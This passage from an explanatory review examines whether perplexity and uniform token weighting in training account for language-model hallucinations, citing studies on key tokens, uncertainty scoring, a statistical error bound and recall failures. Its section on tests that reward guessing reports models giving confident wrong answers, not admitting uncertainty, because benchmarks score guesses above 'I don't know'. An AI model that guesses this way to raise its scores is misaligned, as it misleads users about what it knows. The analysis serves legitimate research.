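| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The results were almost the same with a much smaller reference model, Llama-3.1-8B. But when each model was used to select its own key tokens, the measure didn't separate good models from bad ones.

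The number of tokens that qualify depends on the settings. Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the tokens in the government reports met the first condition. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 9% and adds that perplexity on the other 91% has essentially no correlation with task success. But the near-zero correlations that Fang and colleagues describe are for the non-answer tokens in LongEval and for all the tokens in the reports together.

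*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied both conditions to 10,000 texts from the same collection, with 4,096 tokens of recent text, and only 1.42% of tokens met them. At that share, an increase in a model's loss on key tokens from 1 nat to 2 would raise its average loss by only 0.014 nats and its perplexity by about 1.4%.

Leaving out the other tokens makes the measurement noisier. The texts in that study had between 6 and 7,127 key tokens each. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which used a different reference model, found an average of only 80 per document. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores sometimes become extremely large.

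Key tokens are not the same as factual tokens. Lovelace's birthplace in a short biography would not be a key token, because the model has to recall it from training, not from an earlier page. A technical term or a repeated phrase could be a key token without stating a fact.

The usual average also works well in some settings. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity on short texts correlates strongly with performance on short-text tasks. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out a model's reasoning, ordinary perplexity correlated better with the results than the key-token version (a rank correlation of 0.82, against 0.60 and 0.62). Distant text also helps many tokens, not just a few. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the length of the preceding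 text lowered the loss on over 40% of tokens in almost all settings, but many of those gains may be far below the 2 nats that Fang and colleagues require.

### Confident mistakes

Perplexity has weaknesses besides averaging. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied both the average and the loss itself in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

They study the average using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. A model that confidently copies a very long string of zeros makes nearly the same predictions when one of the zeros is replaced by a 1, so it copies that digit wrongly. The loss on that digit may be large, but it is bounded in practice, and averaging divides it by the length of the string. If the loss is 10 nats and the string has 10,000 digits, the mistake adds only 0.001 nats to the average. They prove that, for a wide class of models, a wrong copy can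 have an average loss arbitrarily close to that of a correct one.

The loss itself also favors cautious models. For yes-or-no questions, suppose a model is right with frequency a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c. Its average loss is

$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity. Restricting the average to factual tokens wouldn't fix this.

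Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to say whether a string contained an odd number of ones, and saved copies of it during training. On strings of the length used in training, copies with lower loss tended to score better (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, eight times the longest in training, copies with higher loss tended to score better, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

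### Falling perplexity and unstable recall

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) compared perplexity directly with factual recall in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* They continued training three finished models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and Llama with 1 billion and 8 billion, on new text. The text was 9,171 Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places, downloaded in January 2025. After each of ten passes through the articles, they asked the model ten questions about each person or place and measured how many words of the correct answer it produced.

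Perplexity fell steadily, but recall went up and down. OLMo's recall rose from about 41% before training to a peak of 49% after two passes, then declined. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model peaked after nine passes and the 1-billion-parameter one after seven. Most of the gains were for people and places that many documents mention. Even the "low-frequency" ones appeared in at least 1,000 documents of a public pre-training collection, so the experiment didn't include truly obscure subjects.

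The researchers then trained the smallest model for 100 passes on just the 100 main articles. Recall peaked at 37–38% after three to five passes, then fell to 20–23%, below the roughly 30% it scored before this training. Perplexity fell quickly and levelled off, and did not reflect the drop in recall. With the right article in its prompt, the same model scored about 60%.

However, the collapse may not be specific to facts. The model's accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30% within ten passes, which is close to guessing. A model that is losing its general ability to answer questions will also give worse answers about Wikipedia articles, as Hu and colleagues found with their news stream. The peak at three to five passes comes from a single run of a small model, and all the training used LoRA instead of updating every parameter.

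The perplexity in this experiment covers every token, so it can't show whether averaging hid the loss of the facts. Perplexity on the names alone might have fallen steadily too. Models that memorized single invented biographies but couldn't use the facts elsewhere would also have scored well on perplexity measured on the original text.

### Which words account for a difference in perplexity?

Researchers often test a model by checking whether it gives a correct text a lower perplexity than an incorrect one. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) examined where the difference comes from.

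In one task, the prompt labels "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" as ambiguous and "Andrei approached the person who had a green chair" as unambiguous. A second prompt swaps the labels. A good model should assign the second prompt a lower probability, mainly because of differences at "with" and "who had", which the researchers call the pivotal tokens. They match up the tokens of the two prompts and compute the pivotal tokens' share of the total absolute difference in perplexity. A second score subtracts the median token's share and also records whether perplexity at the pivotal tokens was lower in the correct prompt.

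The experiments used four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On a control task with nonsense words and one real word, the real word accounted for most of the difference. On the ambiguity task, the pivotal tokens accounted for the largest part of the difference, and sometimes all of it. But on two grammar tasks, with pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", the pivotal tokens accounted for at most half of it, as measured by the second score. The pivotal tokens' share was unrelated to how often a model chose the correct prompt.

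The rest of the difference comes from other words, whose probabilities change when an earlier word changes. In sentences about stereotypes, for instance, part of the difference came from the final full stop, which can reflect whether the model expected the sentence to continue.

Prins and colleagues didn't test factual statements, and they note that their method suits only tasks in which a few words clearly make the difference. The same check would be useful for facts, though. If a model gives a lower perplexity to "Lovelace was born in London in 1815" than to the version with "Paris", some of the gap may come from "in 1815", so the lower perplexity alone isn't evidence that the model knows the birthplace.

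### Is the model sure of the fact or of the wording?

A model's own answer can be scored the same way, by averaging the log probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. This mean log probability is the negative of the average loss. Many systems use it, or something close to it, as a sign of how sure the model is.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give three answers to a question about the capital of France that show why it is unreliable. The probabilities behind these losses are invented:

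| Answer | Loss on the first token | Loss on the city | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| The capital of France is Madrid. | 0.69 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| It's Paris. | 3.00 | 0.03 | 0.84 |

The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 in both correct answers, but the short answer's average loss is six times that of the longer one because "It" is an unlikely first word. The false answer has a lower average loss than the short true one because its other tokens are easy to predict and there are more of them.

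Hoche and colleagues trained a small second model to tell apart answers that state different facts. It reads a question and an answer, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and averages the vectors to represent the answer. Training pulls correct answers to the same question together and pushes wrong ones away. A token with a longer vector has more influence on the average, so the researchers use the vector's length to measure how much the token matters to the answer.

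They then used these lengths as weights when averaging the entropy at each token of the answer. They measured success by the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across six models and six question sets, half of them about images, the weights raised this chance from 0.640 to 0.678. It rose from 0.669 to 0.769 on the trivia questions but fell from 0.738 to 0.699 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

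The same second model was more useful for comparing whole answers. When the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and used the model to measure how much the answers agreed, the best score was 0.759. Weighting the tokens of a single answer therefore achieves only part of the possible improvement.

### Scoring one name at a time

Averaging uncertainty over a single name instead of the whole answer keeps easy words from diluting the score. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this on *HalluEntity*, a collection of biographies written by ChatGPT in which 18,785 names and other units of meaning are marked as true or false. They combined token-level uncertainty scores from 17 models into one score per unit.

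The workshop version of *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025) reports that scores based on individual token probabilities tended to flag too many units as false. Methods that also used the surrounding text did better but were still far from reliable.

Averaging the loss over a whole answer can hide a false name among easily predicted words. Scoring each token separately can mistake an unusual but true name for a false one, because a true name can have a high loss when its first token is hard to predict or when the writer could have given a date instead.

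Later systems check the claims in an answer. *Enoki* (2026) extracts fact-like statements and verifies each one. It scored 0.797 on HalluEntity by the same measure, compared with 0.776 for GPT-5.2 when simply asked to find the errors.

### A poor measurement and a usable training signal

An average score reduces a whole text to one number, but training uses each token's gradient. A mention of a rare fact can therefore have a strong effect on the model even when learning the fact changes the average too little to notice.

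Veličković and colleagues argue that the problem extends to training. They write that the gradient on a wrongly copied string shrinks to zero as the string gets longer, so the model can't learn both strings. But the gradient shrinks because it is divided by the string's length. The wrong digit still produces a large gradient, and in a batch of fixed size it has the same weight as any other token. Such digits are hard to learn because they are rare.

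Fang and colleagues also tested whether other weights would train a better model for long documents. Their loss, LongCE, multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a maximum of five, so a token that the distant text makes three times as probable counts three times. After 200 training steps on books, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered 46% of LongEval questions correctly, compared with 24% under uniform weighting. In four other combinations of model, data and method, the gain was between 2 and 16 points. On LongBench, a broader test, all five gains were below 3 points.

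The weight depends on which token came next, so by the rule derived earlier it should tilt the model towards words that the distant text makes more likely. That suits LongEval, where the model has to copy a number from the prompt. The test therefore measures how well the model reads the prompt, and doesn't show whether similar weights would help it recall facts from training.

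## How much of hallucination can uniform weighting explain?

If models write false statements because factual tokens get too little weight in training, giving those tokens more weight should remove many of the errors. The effect should be smaller if the errors have other causes. The training text may never state the fact, the model may guess because developers' tests reward guessing, or the model may have learned the fact but fail to produce it.

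| Explanation | What should reduce errors | Errors that should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Factual tokens have too little weight | Extra weight on them | Facts the text states once or never |
| The text never states the fact | More text, or declining to answer | Facts the text states often |
| Tests reward guessing | Penalties for wrong answers | Answers the model is confident about |
| The model fails to produce what it has learned | Clues in the question, or reasoning before the answer | Facts the model never learned |

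### Which facts should extra weight help?

Under the first explanation, the effect of extra weight on a fact depends on how often the text states it. Suppose a model learns a fact after 20 mentions (an invented threshold) and a weight of five makes each mention count five times. The extra weight then matters only for facts mentioned 4 to 19 times. If mentions follow Zipf's law, about 1/m of the facts in the text appear at least m times.

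| Mentions in the training text | Share of facts | Uniform weights | Weight of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 75% | Not learned | Not learned |
| 4 to 19 | 20% | Not learned | Learned |
| 20 or more | 5% | Learned | Learned |

The model would learn 25% of these facts instead of 5%, but still none of the facts missing from the text. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model seems to learn less from identical mentions than from varied ones.

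### Facts missing from the training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) that a model that imitates its training text well must make false statements at a certain minimum rate. Their result concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Alan Turing devised a rule that uses the share of once-seen items in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By this rule, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. A model that imitates the source writes such statements equally often, but it can only guess the date, and a guess is right about one time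 in 365. About 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

These errors concern the birthdays that the text leaves out, not those it gives once. The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an ideal learner that remembers every birthday it has read, even if only once, and guesses the rest at random. This learner also gets about 20% wrong, so giving the date too little weight can't be the cause of these errors.

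The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to its likelier answers and how often those answers occur in the source.

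With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million, but there is no guaranteed minimum for a few thousand. The proof assumes that the text contains no errors and each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when these assumptions fail.

Uniform weighting does play a part in this explanation, because it keeps δ small. In a talk about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala explains that any local optimum of the next-token loss is calibrated in this sense. If the model gave its more likely answers too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so the model would not be at a local optimum.

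### Could another weighting escape the bound?

The theorem covers any procedure that turns training examples into a model, including training with any token weights, because the trained model can't depend on answers missing from the training text. The proof in effect draws each missing birthday at random after training, so no weighting of the training tokens can help a model predict it.

A weighting can still change the error rate by making the model miscalibrated. Suppose that, for people whose birthdays are missing, a uniformly trained model gives a date 40% of the time and otherwise writes "I don't know". Because the ideal probability is proportional to weight times frequency, other weights would change these figures as follows.

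| Weights | Gives a date, nearly always wrong | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40% | 60% |
| Five on dates | 77% | 23% |
| Five on "I don't know" | 12% | 88% |

Extra weight on the factual tokens nearly doubles the errors. Giving more weight to admissions of ignorance reduces them, but if that weight is the same for every person, the model also declines more often when it has learned the birthday. To avoid this, a developer would have to find out first which facts the model lacks, as Gekhman and colleagues did before they replaced the answers to unknown questions.

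### Tests that reward guessing

Later stages of training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Only one of the ten influential tests the researchers examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

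They show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%. With a point deducted for each wrong answer, however, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, they fell from about 44% to 14%.

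Many of the wrong answers were therefore guesses that a simple check could catch without any change in training. This doesn't explain why the models lacked the answers. A model may not have learned a fact because the fact got too little weight in training, and may answer anyway because of the tests, so the two explanations can account for some of the same errors.

### An experiment in which every token is factual

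Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound with a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. They took 20,000 film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more often than others, drew 5,000 for training, and had the model generate 5,000 records. They counted any generated record that matched none of the true ones as a hallucination.

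When a few records were far more common than the rest, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 45% as the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 80%. The link was much weaker when the researchers drew the number of repetitions from a bell curve, where the share seen only once stayed between 70% and 90%.

The records contain no filler words, so factual items had all the weight, yet almost half of the generated records could still be false. Some of these errors come from the model's short context rather than from missing facts. For example, after "Science Fiction", a bigram model can generate any year that follows that genre in its data, whatever the film.

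The researchers then counted some training records twice in the model. Miscalibration rose sharply when they duplicated 312 of the 5,000 records (6%). Hallucination fell as miscalibration rose, by up to half in the training sets with many records that appeared only once. When they duplicated all 5,000, both measures returned to their starting values, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

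A second copy doubles the weight of a whole example, so the experiment doesn't test whether factual tokens need more weight than the words around them. The model probably improved because it repeated the duplicated records more often and produced fewer of the others. Miao and Kearns suggest that developers could put selected duplicates back into the training data of large models, but didn't test this. Their experiment with a large model, Gemini, put invented statements in the prompt and involved no training.

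### When the right answer already has some probability

Models sometimes answer wrongly even when they assign the right answer a substantial probability. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, asked Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short questions each. They summed the probabilities of all tokens that could begin any accepted form of the correct answer. If the total was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong, they called the error a commitment failure.

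In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of 0.50 to tokens that could begin it, including 0.24 to "Saint" and 0.12 to "St". But a single wrong token, "Mos", had 0.31, so software that always picks the most probable token chose it.

The table shows results for models with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

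| Model | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Wrong from the first token, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 47% | 10.2% |

The model chooses its answer at a specific position in the text, which in short answers from these models is the first token. In 500 full-sentence answers from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of tokens that begin the right answer was close to zero at every position except one, where it averaged 0.92 in correct responses and 0.77 in wrong ones.

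However, the first column of percentages probably overstates how often the models had learned the answer. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token was right and the error came later, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". In such a case, the probability on "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith". The second column is more reliable, and it never exceeds about a tenth of the errors. Even in that column, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 is unsure of it.

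Extra weight on factual tokens might raise the right answer's probability further, but much of the models' confidence in wrong answers seems to come from instruction tuning. When an answer went wrong at the first token, models without this tuning gave the wrong token a probability of about 0.30 at every size. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, that probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest.

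Yeom and colleagues suggest that software could combine the probabilities of an answer's different forms before choosing, without retraining the model. Judging by their figures, this would probably correct few answers in large models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 99% of the right answer's probability was already on one token, and the wrong token was on average 1.45 times as probable as all the right ones together.

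### Dividing errors between learning and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) come closest to dividing up the errors by cause. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but could not recall.

To check whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right. To count as known, the fact also had to pass four questions without the passage. The answer to two of them was the item that comes second in the passage, and the answer to the other two was the first.

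The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when answering directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. For GPT-5.2, failures to recall encoded facts made up more than 70% of the errors.

Extra token weight can do little for a fact the model has already encoded when the fact appears in its original passage. If the model completes the passage correctly nine times out of ten, the push from the fact's token is about 0.2, compared with almost 2 for an unknown fact. A weight of five raises the 0.2 only to about 1. If this division is accurate, uniform weighting could account for fewer than 30% of GPT-5.2's errors on these facts.

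Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Most of the smallest model's errors therefore involve facts that it never stored, and giving those facts extra weight in training could in principle help.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so even the strongest models have probably encoded a smaller share of the facts on obscure web pages. The passages may also make some facts look better learned than they are. The researchers excluded facts that a reader could guess from the passage, but a partial clue can still help a model choose between two answers.

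### The case for the weighting explanation

Defenders can reply that real models, unlike the ideal learner in the proof, have limited memory, so the weights could influence which facts a model has room for. Gemma 3's improvement with size supports the idea that capacity matters. But if the weights work this way, extra weight should help small models most, and the lead of Heimann and Jacob's balanced loss over uniform weights grew with model size. However, their smallest model may have been too weak to learn the answers under either loss.

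Uniform weighting is a more plausible explanation for errors about facts that the training text repeats a moderate number of times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't explain invented references to books and articles. Publications usually appear in many places, such as authors' web pages and other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. The researchers suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Too little weight could be part of the reason, since a reference is a long string of exact details that may appear only a few dozen times.

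The strongest evidence for the weighting explanation is still that extra weight helped when researchers taught models chosen facts. But Heimann and Jacob showed the model every altered statute value the same number of times, so we can't tell from their results whether extra weight helps most with facts that appear moderately often.

In the strongest models, recall seems to be the larger problem for rare facts too. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones it had encoded. Better encoding of rare facts could close only the 5-point gap in encoding, which is much smaller than the 21-point gap in recall.

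Weak learning may also contribute to the second gap, since balanced weights made the model more likely to write the altered statute values on its own. But a popular fact also benefits from appearing in many different wordings, which extra weight doesn't provide.
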